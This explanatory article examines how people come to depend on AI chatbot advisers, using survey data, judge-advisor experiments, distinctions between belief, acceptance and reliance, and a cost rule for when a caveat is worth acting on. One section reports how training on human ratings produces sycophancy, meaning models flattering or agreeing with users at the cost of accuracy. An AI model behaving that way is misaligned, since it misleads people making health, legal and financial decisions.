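# How people come to depend on AI advisers, and why the caveats they accept often go unheeded

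## How people take advice from AI chatbots

An AI adviser is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that someone uses to help decide what to believe or do. Companies mostly sell these systems as general assistants, but people also ask them about symptoms, debts, marriages and contracts. The answers often include caveats, which are qualifications that give the reader a reason to treat an answer with more care. Researchers have begun to study how far people follow these answers, whether the caveats have any effect, and whether regular users become less able or less willing to decide alone.

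For example, an employee who is losing a job might be offered severance pay in return for signing an agreement. The employee describes the offer to a chatbot and asks whether to accept. The chatbot replies that the offer looks fair, adds that it has not seen the contract, and advises having a lawyer read the non-compete clause, which restricts which employers the person may work for next. The employee types, "Understood, I know you're not a lawyer," and signs that evening without consulting one.

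The decision may have been sound, since the offer may have been good and the clause harmless. Oddly, though, the employee accepted the chatbot's caveats, added another, and then apparently acted as if there had been none. How did the employee come to rely on the answer? What might have limited that reliance, whether in the chatbot's wording, the product's design or somewhere outside it? And how could anyone tell whether this was one hurried decision or a sign of dependence, a lasting pattern in which a person cannot decide without the adviser, feels unable to, or no longer considers alternatives? A transcript of the evening could help answer the first two questions but would help little with the third, because it wouldn't show how the employee made decisions before, or would have decided without the chatbot.

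### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the writer wrote, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve similar predictions. The model answers a question by extending the conversation one fragment at a time. Its assessment of the severance offer therefore depends on general patterns from training and on what the employee typed. Some chatbots can also search the web or read an uploaded file, but this employee uploaded nothing.

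A model with only this training continues text well but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Training a chatbot on human ratings is limited by what raters can judge. A rater usually can't check whether a severance offer is fair, but can see at once whether an answer is clear, polite and on the asker's side. Suppose that, between two equally accurate answers, raters pick the more agreeable one 55 times in 100. The scoring model then learns to score agreement slightly higher, even though no rater asked for flattery, and training applies that small difference across a great many examples. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency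 to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. An employee who writes "this seems fair, I should just sign, right?" is inviting the chatbot to agree.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which advice from several models was more sycophantic than crowdsourced human advice. But in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared top-voted Reddit replies on everyday well-being with replies from language models, and ranked the models higher on effectiveness, warmth and willingness to ask them for advice again. The older GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the worry that an adviser can be more likeable without being more candid.

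### One answer instead of a page of results

If the employee had typed the question into a traditional search engine, the results might have included a law firm's page, a government guide and a forum thread. These have different authors and often disagree, so the reader has to open a few and work out which apply. This is tedious, but it shows that the question has more than one answer. A chatbot combines such material out of the reader's view and returns a single text fitted to the details of the case. The prose is equally smooth whether the evidence behind a sentence is strong or thin, so the reader loses one cue to how reliable the sentence is.

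In recent experiments, people were less likely to decline to answer a question when they could consult an AI model, according to Valerio Capraro, a psychologist at the University of Milan-Bicocca and one of the researchers, who described the work to IBM Think. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers had picked questions that the model nearly always got wrong. People without the model declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Accuracy was also lower among those with access to the model, at 9.2% compared with 27.5% for those working alone. When the researchers paid for correct answers and charged for wrong ones, participants were more careful, but those with the model still declined far less often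 than those without it.

The drop in accuracy is largely due to the choice of questions, so it doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is the more interesting result. But the study compared having the model with having no help at all, so it didn't test the plausible claim that a chatbot's answer reduces doubt more than a page of search results would.

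### The judge-advisor experiment

Capraro told IBM Think that the participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", and contrasted this with psychologists' long-standing finding that people move part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. That finding comes from the judge-advisor experiment, a method that Sniezek and Buckley set out in 1995 and that researchers have since applied to AI.

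In this procedure, a participant, called the "judge", answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The change between the judge's two answers measures the advice's influence. For example, if an employee first guesses that ten weeks' pay would be fair, an adviser suggests twenty, and the employee settles on thirteen, the advice has moved the employee three tenths of the way to the adviser's answer.

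Moving three tenths of the way towards advice is close to the usual result. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards advisers described neutrally, and 48% towards advisers who sounded expert. Results from single studies ranged from 11% among German students estimating calories to 75% among children of about five deciding how much to feed some animals. The age, gender and culture of the people receiving advice made no detectable difference.

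People usually give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. This tends to make their estimates less accurate. When two people estimate something independently and in good faith, the average of their estimates usually beats a single estimate, so it would be sensible to move about halfway toward the adviser's. One explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own answer but can't see the adviser's. If that is right, people might discount advice less when it comes from a chatbot that supplies reasons at length, and more on request, than when it is a stranger's estimate given without reasons.

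To study advice from AI, researchers mostly use the same method but replace the human adviser with an AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, identified the features the explanation had highlighted to show they had read it, and predicted again. Participants can't move partway toward the advice on a yes-or-no question, so the researchers look at whether they switch answers and how their confidence changes.

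People do not automatically defer to machines. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial agents of differing skill. Participants adjusted to each agent's skill but still gave their own judgment too much weight, even when the researchers told them how good they and the agent were. This hurt their performance most when the agent was highly skilled.

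This looks like the reverse of the film-quiz result, probably because the tasks differed. The dot-watchers had seen the evidence themselves and committed to an answer before any advice arrived, and the agents offered only a line on a screen and a confidence rating, with no argument. The quiz participants had to recall details that few people remember. The employee's situation seems closer to the quiz, since she had not recorded a first answer, knew little about non-compete law, and had a fluent paragraph to read. In judge-advisor experiments, participants give a first answer before they see advice, which people seeking everyday advice often don't do. Most such experiments also involve a single exchange of estimates, whereas the employee had a conversation and then had to decide whether to sign.

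Experiments with real conversations have had mixed results on whether people follow AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a donation after chatting with a language model, after chatting with a person, or with no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. (Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the result held among those people alone.) By contrast, *Tailored to you* cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The first study observed a decision rather than relying on what people said they had done, which is a reason to trust it more. But many people already have settled views about donating, so advice may affect that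 decision less than others.

### How many people ask

According to Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 49% of US adults use chatbots at all. The share ranges from 66% of those under 30 to 23% of those 65 and older. The estimated share of people who seek advice from chatbots depends heavily on how the question is worded and which group the percentage is based on.

The best figures are for health. In the same February survey, Pew Research Center found that 20% of US adults use chatbots for medical advice. Pew asked about eight specific health purposes in June, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% named at least one. A quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found a similar total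 of 32% for physical or mental health over the past year. It noted that search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some people get AI health information without seeking it. In a separate poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Use of chatbots for personal advice is harder to measure, partly because it overlaps with companionship and emotional support. In a February Pew survey, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that 34% of Americans aged 18 to 24 have ever sought mental health support from one. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 31% of weekly users turn to chatbots at least occasionally for personal support, including help with important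 decisions. This result may not apply to the wider public, because their respondents came from an online panel in which 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% of people in Britain in an Ipsos survey they cite. The share is smaller when conversations are counted instead of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought such guidance in roughly 6% of sampled chats.

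JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* is the closest match to the severance case among studies of legal problems. The British law-reform charity ran the survey with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of 1,428 people with a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot for help, and the conversations they shared included questions about dismissal and employment rights. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% had used AI alone. However, chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9%, compared with 44.6% of everyone else).

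Gallup found that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance in the past year asked AI, as Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. Three quarters of adults sought guidance, so the share of all adults is about 14%. Morga (2026) covered the same poll in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, a headline that omits that the figure covers only people who sought guidance. In Britain, the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% use AI for personal finance, and 61% of those ask it to suggest what they should do.

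### When there is no affordable professional

The employee can follow the chatbot's advice to have a lawyer read the clause only if they can find and pay one, and many people can't. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. JUSTICE notes that the disputes people took to chatbots largely fall outside legal aid. Kemp reports that among Americans who sought financial guidance, 14% of those under financial stress had worked with a professional adviser, compared with 60% of those Gallup classed as financially fulfilled.

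Most users consult chatbots in addition to other help, not as a substitute for professionals they cannot afford. In KFF's poll, speed was the most common major reason for using them, at 65%, and 58% of those who asked about physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. Pew found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income Americans. A minority of users turn to chatbots because they can't get other help. When one of them ignores the advice to "ask a lawyer", the reason may be the lawyer's fee rather than trust in the chatbot.

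People who use AI instead of a professional adviser lose the protection of the adviser's professional duties. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner quoted by Morga, points out that no AI is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Many users do not realise how little protection they have. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% believed they could complain to the firm or to the financial ombudsman.

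## What separates reliance from dependence

A user who wrongly believes that an ombudsman would take up their complaint may follow a chatbot's advice more readily than one who knows that no ombudsman would. In everyday speech, people might say that this user trusts the chatbot, relies on it or depends on it, but a caveat might reduce one of these without affecting the others. A warning may lower someone's trust in the chatbot, for instance, but they may still depend on it if they have nobody else to ask.

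Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain. Acceptance means going ahead on an assessment without disputing it, whatever one privately believes. Reliance is behavior. People rely on an adviser when they let its output fully or partly determine what they decide or do. They overrely when the advice is wrong and they could have done better without it. Dependence is a lasting pattern of being unable or unwilling to decide without the adviser.

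The employee with the severance offer could show any of these without the next. She might trust the chatbot on contracts in general but dispute its answer this time because a colleague got twice as much. She might accept the answer without relying on it, if she would have signed regardless. If the offer is fair, she can rely on the answer without overrelying. And she might overrely without becoming dependent, if she signs away the right to work for the only other employer in town but never asks a chatbot anything again.

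A person can also have the later items on the list without the earlier ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as the employee would if her deadline were midnight. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use "overdependence" for a pattern of letting a machine's processes replace one's own judgment and learning, and they argue that overdependence and overreliance can each arise without the other. For example, someone who asks an AI before every decision and always gets good advice is dependent on it but has not overrelied on it.

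Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement about trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) discusses accounts on which trusting someone involves believing that they have taken one's interests as their own, which is a strange thing to believe of a system with no goodwill. These accounts may be right about trust in the full sense, but expecting an AI to help is enough to explain why people follow its advice.

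### Believing an answer and accepting it

Someone who says "it may be wrong" and then acts as if it were right may still have meant what they said. L. J. Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) offers a distinction that could explain this. Beliefs form in response to evidence whether one likes it or not, and they come in degrees. Acceptance is an active policy. Cohen's definition, quoted in Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, is that to accept a claim is to adopt a "policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise, in some contexts or in all. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she argues the case and still believe he did it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) applies the same idea to people who treat a chatbot as conscious without judging that it is.

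Acceptance, unlike belief, is all or nothing, and this may be what matters most for the employee. Suppose she is 80% confident that the offer is fair. She still has to either sign the agreement or not. Once she signs, she treats "the offer is fair" as a premise, and her remaining doubt has no effect unless she acts on it separately, such as by waiting a day or calling a lawyer. "It may be wrong" can therefore be an honest report of what she believes, even though she acts on what she has accepted.

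Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that one would not accept in another. *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (Lynch, 2022) quotes at length one of Bratman's examples, about a man planning a building project. The man has only a range of estimates for each contractor, so he takes it for granted that every bill will come in at the top of its range. This is sensible because running out of money halfway through is much worse than having some left over. If someone offered him a bet on the total, he would reason differently.

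The employee, by contrast, assumes that the clause is harmless, even though her more serious mistake would be to sign one that keeps her out of work. So the distinction can explain how she is sincere, but it doesn't show that she is reasonable. It also helps identify a later danger, that she will use the premise for a purpose she never checked it for. She accepted it to settle the matter that evening, but three months later she might rely on it to tell a new employer that she is free to start.

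Soter's own account raises a difficulty for this explanation. She argues that accepting something against one's belief takes continuing effort, because one has to notice and block the belief each time it would normally guide one's thinking, and that people slip back into the belief when distracted. The employee doesn't seem to have made any such effort. Perhaps the fluent answer convinced her that the offer was fair, and she accepted "I know you're not a lawyer" only for the sake of the conversation. An experiment that distracted people just before they acted could help tell these explanations apart. Distraction should make any doubt they were holding back return, but it should make little difference if they believed the answer all along.

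### Wrong answers, troubling patterns and regret

Neither explanation settles whether the employee relied too much. Researchers studying AI-assisted decisions usually test for this by checking whether the person accepted a wrong output. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, or following advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Ten used the plain form of this test, scoring people on whether they ended up with the AI's wrong answers. That method counts people as overreliant even if they gave the same wrong answer before seeing any advice. Another ten used a version that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

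The error test is easy to apply when there is an answer key, but much harder to apply to advice about a severance offer. For open-ended matters, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes, so that overreliance means relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. That is more practical, though the result may take months to appear, and good advice can still lead to a bad one. If two employees behave identically but only one has a fair offer, the test puts them in different categories, which is odd. And because the test assesses one answer at a time, it can't detect dependence on an adviser that is nearly always right.

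Emotional support has no wrong answers to count, so Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a different threshold in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Under their pattern test, reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adults who used Character.AI and Replika, two services whose chatbots people use as friends, partners or confidants. They excluded another 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories.

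The researchers used 44 published papers to list 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgment on emotional matters or claiming that only it can meet one's needs. They used another 69 to list 35 possible harms, including distress, loss of autonomy and damage to other relationships. Keeping the lists separate was a good decision because it let them ask whether the behaviours go together with harm instead of assuming so.

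Between three and five of the paper's authors labelled each transcript independently, turn by turn, and kept the labels that a majority supported. They agreed fairly well. The median score was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. (That covers 36 of the 49 labels; the other 13 were harms that never appeared.)

At least one of the 14 behaviours occurred in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of those messages. Harms that the coders could link to the chatbot appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

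It would be a mistake to read the 63% as the share of people who overrely. Two labels, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life, made up 62% of everything the coders marked, and the researchers don't regard either as harmful in itself. The behaviours closest to dependence were much rarer:

| Behaviour | Transcripts (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Seeking comfort or support from the chatbot itself | 16 |
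| Giving it authority over emotionally important judgments | 13 |
| Claiming that it alone can meet one's needs | 5 |
| Saying one has no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The researchers define overreliance by three marks, one of which is compulsion. Yet they found only one instance of compulsive return, and it was the label they agreed on least (0.53). The limited data probably explain this. Only 63 people's exports had usable dates, and the median history among them covered a tenth of a day, or about two and a half hours, which is too short to show a habit of coming back. The pattern test may well be right for dependence, but this study could apply it only to rather short stretches of conversation.

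The association with harm is also weaker evidence than it appears. The list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and the list of harms includes "dependency", so some overlap was likely. The two labels occurred together 11 times. The study is observational, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the behaviours caused the harms.

The researchers also tested whether three open-source language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. For 12 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard for accuracy. None met it for the two rarest, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. The test material contained one real example for every four non-examples, a much higher share than in ordinary conversation, so a deployed detector would raise more false alarms. The researchers also picked the best of many set-ups using the same transcripts, which tends to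 overstate accuracy.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a general-purpose assistant. They graded dependence from "none", where the AI is one resource among many and the user functions normally without it, to "severe", where the user can't get through the day without it. This scale fits advice better than the companion labels do because it is based on how the user functions when the adviser is unavailable. A single conversation rarely shows that unless the user mentions it.

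Any pattern test needs someone to decide which patterns are bad. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that their labels could reflect assumptions about how people should seek support. One way to avoid imposing an outsider's standard is to ask whether the person, on reflection, would endorse their reliance. This test also appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it intends its models to have. A busy parent who lets a chatbot plan every meal may be glad to be rid of the task, while another with the same habit may be dismayed to realise that they can no longer cook without instructions. The test rightly treats only the second parent's reliance as a problem.

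Asking people to reflect on whether they endorse their reliance on an AI may not reveal dependence, because dependence can affect their reflection. Someone who has stopped considering alternatives has little to compare the adviser with, and someone who has lost confidence in their own judgment will naturally approve of using a better one. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that people can depend on an AI for a belief and still feel that they reached it on their own, because the dependence lies in where the belief came from, whether or not they notice it. They imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to shop, goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests, and keeps going until the habit seems like a personal preference. The newcomer would endorse the habit if asked.

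Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that approval is a poor guide. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But giving a thumbs-up involves little reflection. A better version of the test would wait until people have spent some time away from the adviser, know how often it is wrong, and have recently made a few decisions alone. But if endorsement counts only when people have already shown that they can manage without the adviser, the result depends mostly on that ability, which makes the test close to the pattern test again.

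In the reflection test, a person's regret seems to be good evidence that they relied too much, but their endorsement is weak evidence that they didn't, unless they could still decide without help. The error test remains the best of the three for a single decision with a checkable answer. For dependence, the test has to be the pattern, with the person's own view as a check on whether the pattern matters.

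### Is relying on a good adviser harmless?

Some people would reject the whole worry. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People rely on experts all the time, usually without being able to check what they say, and are better off for it.
2. On many questions, an AI adviser is as good as the expert a person would otherwise ask.
3. Replacing one adviser with another that is equally good loses nothing.
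4. So on those questions, relying on the AI loses nothing.

It is hard to deny that people do well to rely on experts. Whether an AI is as good depends on the question, but it plausibly already is for many, and an objection that works only while the models are poor won't last long. The weak point is the claim that equally good advisers are interchangeable, because "good" here means accurate, and an expert can provide more than accuracy.

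The most obvious difference is accountability, the professional duties and routes to redress that a chatbot's users give up. *Limits of trust in medical AI* adds that trusting people obliges them at least to try to do what they are trusted to do. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly, but it is unclear how she could. Defenders of the argument can reply that accountability compensates for mistakes without making the advice better, and that people take advice from friends who owe them no professional duty. They can add that the gap is a matter of law and contract, so a company could close it by accepting liability for its chatbot. These replies seem mostly right, although a professional who could be sued also has a reason to take more care when giving advice.

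A family doctor may know that a particular patient plays down pain, while a chatbot may know only what the patient typed. But a lawyer meeting an employee for the first time knows nothing about her either, and a chatbot with access to months of conversations might know far more about a user than a doctor does after a ten-minute appointment, though only from the user's own account. A careful lawyer would insist on seeing the employee's contract, and a chatbot could ask for it too. The difference lies in whether the adviser, human or AI, gets the missing facts before giving an opinion.

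A lawyer's office closes in the evening, so a client who starts worrying at eleven at night has to wait until morning, ask a friend or think it through. A chatbot will answer at once, at any hour. Quick help is a benefit, above all for people who have no other. But the delays and fees of human advisers also happen to limit how often people consult them. Removing that limit makes little difference to one decision but could make a large difference over a year. Whether it does is an empirical question, which can't be settled by arguing that nothing is lost.

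The remaining difference is the ability to notice errors, which matters more as the adviser improves. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable models make errors that are harder to detect, because their wrong answers look more convincing. They also distinguish losing a narrow skill, such as quick mental arithmetic, from losing several connected ones, such as critical reasoning, writing and judgment. A calculator is so reliable that its users rarely need the skill they lost. Models aren't yet that reliable on everything people ask, and someone whose judgment has weakened is less able to notice when one fails.

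Not every user needs to keep the ability to spot errors, provided that enough independent people do. Patients have never been able to check their doctors' reasoning, and medicine works anyway, partly because other doctors can check it. A patient can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere and makes different mistakes. Guingrich and colleagues note that most people who use chatbots use one of a few, so asking a friend may now mean getting the same model's answer twice.

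So something is lost, though the loss may be worth accepting. The argument is a good reason to ask an accurate adviser about a contract, but a much weaker reason to accept losing the ability to read one.

### Four hard cases

A driver who can't cross town without satellite navigation is dependent on it by the definition given above. "Dependent" usually implies criticism, but here it is only a description, and whether the dependence is harmful is a separate question. In the driver's case there is little to criticize, because the skill is narrow, the device is reliable, and the driver will soon notice a closed road or a wrong address. Sharma and colleagues treat navigation in much the same way. They count losing the ability to steer by the stars while gaining GPS as a loss of skill, but they don't think it disempowers anyone, because people don't need that skill to see their situation accurately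 or act on their values.

A patient who has followed the same doctor's advice for twenty years and never considers an alternative is also dependent, at least in medical matters, and this too may be sensible. Sharma and colleagues observe that a doctor has considerable power over what patients understand and which treatments they can get, and that medicine responds with ethical training and a principle of patient autonomy. Patients also limit their trust to the doctor's specialty, and few would let their dermatologist operate on their heart. A general-purpose chatbot has no specialty, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that its versatility can create an illusion that it is competent at everything. Someone who defers to a chatbot as they would to a doctor does so without most of the safeguards that made deferring to the doctor safe.

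The definitions are harder to apply to a tenant who faces eviction, can't afford a lawyer, and asks a chatbot at every step. The tenant literally "cannot decide without the adviser", but that is because lawyers are expensive, and the same person would have been just as stuck before chatbots existed. A tenant who would go straight to a free lawyer if one became available only lacks alternatives, whereas one who would stay with the chatbot, or check everything the lawyer said against it, has begun to depend on it. The definition of overreliance is easier to apply here. If the chatbot's advice turns out to be wrong but the tenant could not have done better without it, the tenant was unlucky and did not over-rely on it.

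An accountant who consults an AI on every tax return but overrules it once a week is the reverse case, a very heavy user who is apparently not dependent. She relies on the AI because its output partly determines what she files, but she still forms her own view and acts on it. Her overruling doesn't prove that she relies on it appropriately, because she may be rejecting correct advice, as the dot-watchers did when they gave too little weight to a highly skilled agent. It doesn't quite prove that she is independent either, because she might have become good at correcting the AI's drafts but bad at starting without one. Asking her to prepare a return without the AI would test this.

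## What a caveat asks for and what counts as acting on it

The accountant overrules her AI about once a week, so she evidently takes into account that it might be wrong. The employee with the severance offer said that the AI might be wrong, then signed anyway. To judge whether she ignored any caveats, we need to know what she would have done if she had taken them seriously, which depends on the kind of caveat.

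| Kind of caveat | Example | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "I'm not sure this clause is enforceable" | Check that point, or give the answer less weight |
| Missing information | "I have heard only one side" | Supply what is missing, or wait until someone can |
| Referral | "Have a lawyer read it" | Consult the lawyer |
| Standing disclaimer, shown with every answer | "AI can make mistakes" | Decide in advance which kinds of answer to check |
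| The user's own | "I know you're only an AI" | Work out what follows from it, and do that |

Acting on a caveat means addressing the specific limitation it describes. If a chatbot has not seen the contract, asking it "are you sure?" achieves nothing, because even a more confident answer would be given without the text. The user could paste in the clause in a minute. Similarly, someone who asks whether their sister behaved badly and reads that the chatbot has only one side of the story can't fix this by describing that side at greater length. They would have to ask the sister, or hold off judging her.

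A standing disclaimer is the hardest kind of caveat to act on, because it gives the user no reason to check one answer rather than another. At most, the user can adopt a policy, such as checking anything to do with money or medicine. A caveat that comes from the user contains no new information for them. The employee's "I know you're not a lawyer" is a good reason to find a lawyer, but she has to draw that conclusion herself.

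### When a caveat goes unheeded

A caveat is unheeded if the person received it, did not reject it, and would have behaved the same way without it. A person can therefore do what a caveat recommends and still leave it unheeded. Suppose the employee had booked a lawyer before she opened the chatbot. When she keeps the appointment, she does what the referral recommends, but she would have done so anyway, so the referral went unheeded without causing harm. If the caveat had instead made her trust the answer more and sign sooner, it would have backfired rather than gone unheeded, because it would have changed her conduct.

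The definition concerns what people do, not what they believe. The caveat "I have not seen your contract" might lower the employee's confidence in the offer from 80% to 70%, which is still enough for her to sign. She could truthfully say she took the caveat into account, but it would still be unheeded, because people can sincerely doubt something and still treat it as settled. When users raise a caveat themselves, the right comparison is with what they would have done if the thought had never occurred to them. Deleting the sentence from the chat would change very little, because they would still have the thought.

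No transcript can show what the employee would have done without the caveat. Researchers can estimate a caveat's effect on a group by showing it to some people at random and not to others, although an average difference of zero could mean either that nobody reacted or that some people grew more cautious and others less. Conversation logs also leave out what users do outside the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to label what users typed after 489,283 chatbot answers. In 368,644 cases the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The paper counts the rest as "accepting" but notes that some of those users may have checked elsewhere. An employee who closed the chat and rang a lawyer would still be counted as accepting.

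A caveat can change nothing for at least five reasons:

- **The person did not notice it.** Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes an experiment with a blog post that carried a statement, in larger bold type, that a company had paid for it. Fewer than half of the readers who saw the statement could recall it.
- **The person did not understand it.** They may understand every word and still not know what to do with it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, argue that people who have no clear idea how a conflict of interest distorts advice don't know how much to discount it, and may simply ignore the disclosure.
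- **The person discounted it.** They noticed it, understood it and gave it little weight.
- **The person had already allowed for it.** Someone who treats every chatbot answer as a well-read friend's opinion has no further adjustment to make.
- **The person could not act on it.** The tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains nothing from "see a lawyer".

It can be hard to tell, even in a large experiment, whether people discounted a caveat or could not act on it. Sah and colleagues worked with the Cleveland Clinic to send patients a letter before their appointments, disclosing that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. The study included just over 1,900 patients, some of whom received an ordinary appointment letter instead. Afterwards, 57% of patients knew about the ties, so the letter had reached many of them, but it had no detectable effect on their trust in the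 doctor or on how many appointments they missed. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it affected their opinion of the doctor. Sah suspects that patients looked for reasons to keep trusting the doctor, which would be discounting. She also notes that it is hard to shop around for another doctor while ill, which would make the caveat nearly impossible to act on.

People may also decide, before reading any particular answer, how much they will check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants had both a chatbot and web search. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on factors such as their prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the answers themselves. If that holds generally, rewording a caveat may have little effect on people who already trust the chatbot.

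When a user doesn't act on a caveat, it isn't always a failure, and when it is, the user isn't always to blame. If they miss a caveat in small grey type, the fault is largely the designer's. If they read it but give it little weight, they are mistaken only if it deserved more. A user who had already allowed for what the caveat says has made no mistake. If someone can't afford the lawyer it recommends, something has gone wrong, but not in their judgment of the advice.

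### When a check is worth making

How much weight does a caveat deserve? For caveats that call for a check, there is a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, r the chance that the check would find the error, L the loss the person would avoid by finding it, and c the cost of checking. Someone who doesn't check faces an expected loss of p × L. Someone who does check pays c, and still suffers the loss if the advice is wrong and the check misses it, so their expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

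p × r × L > c.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong about the severance offer, a lawyer would catch the error 80% of the time, and catching it would save the employee £6,000. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × £6,000 = £480, so if the lawyer charges £150, the employee should pay for it. These numbers are made up, but with the others unchanged, the lawyer is worth paying as long as the chance of an error is above about 3%.

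Suppose the same employee asks which of two similar phone cases to buy. The chatbot might be wrong 30% of the time, three times as often as before, and reading reviews might reveal the mistake half the time. But a bad choice would cost her only about £4, so a quarter of an hour spent checking would save her about 60p on average. She can reasonably ignore "I may be wrong" here, even though the chatbot is more likely to be wrong.

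Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar argument about computer security. He argued that users are being rational, not lazy as experts often say, when they choose weak passwords and click past warnings, because following security advice takes a lot of effort and its benefits are largely speculative. A person who reads twenty chatbot answers a day, and needs five minutes to check each one, would have to spend 100 minutes a day to follow a disclaimer attached to all of them.

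A check also has no value if its result could not change the decision. If the employee's rent is due on Friday and she will sign no matter what the lawyer tells her, finding the error saves her nothing, so L is zero. Checking too much is also a mistake, although it attracts less attention. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put AI models rather than people in 74 scenarios where they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them, and many of the tests could not have changed what came next. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models ran it anyway.

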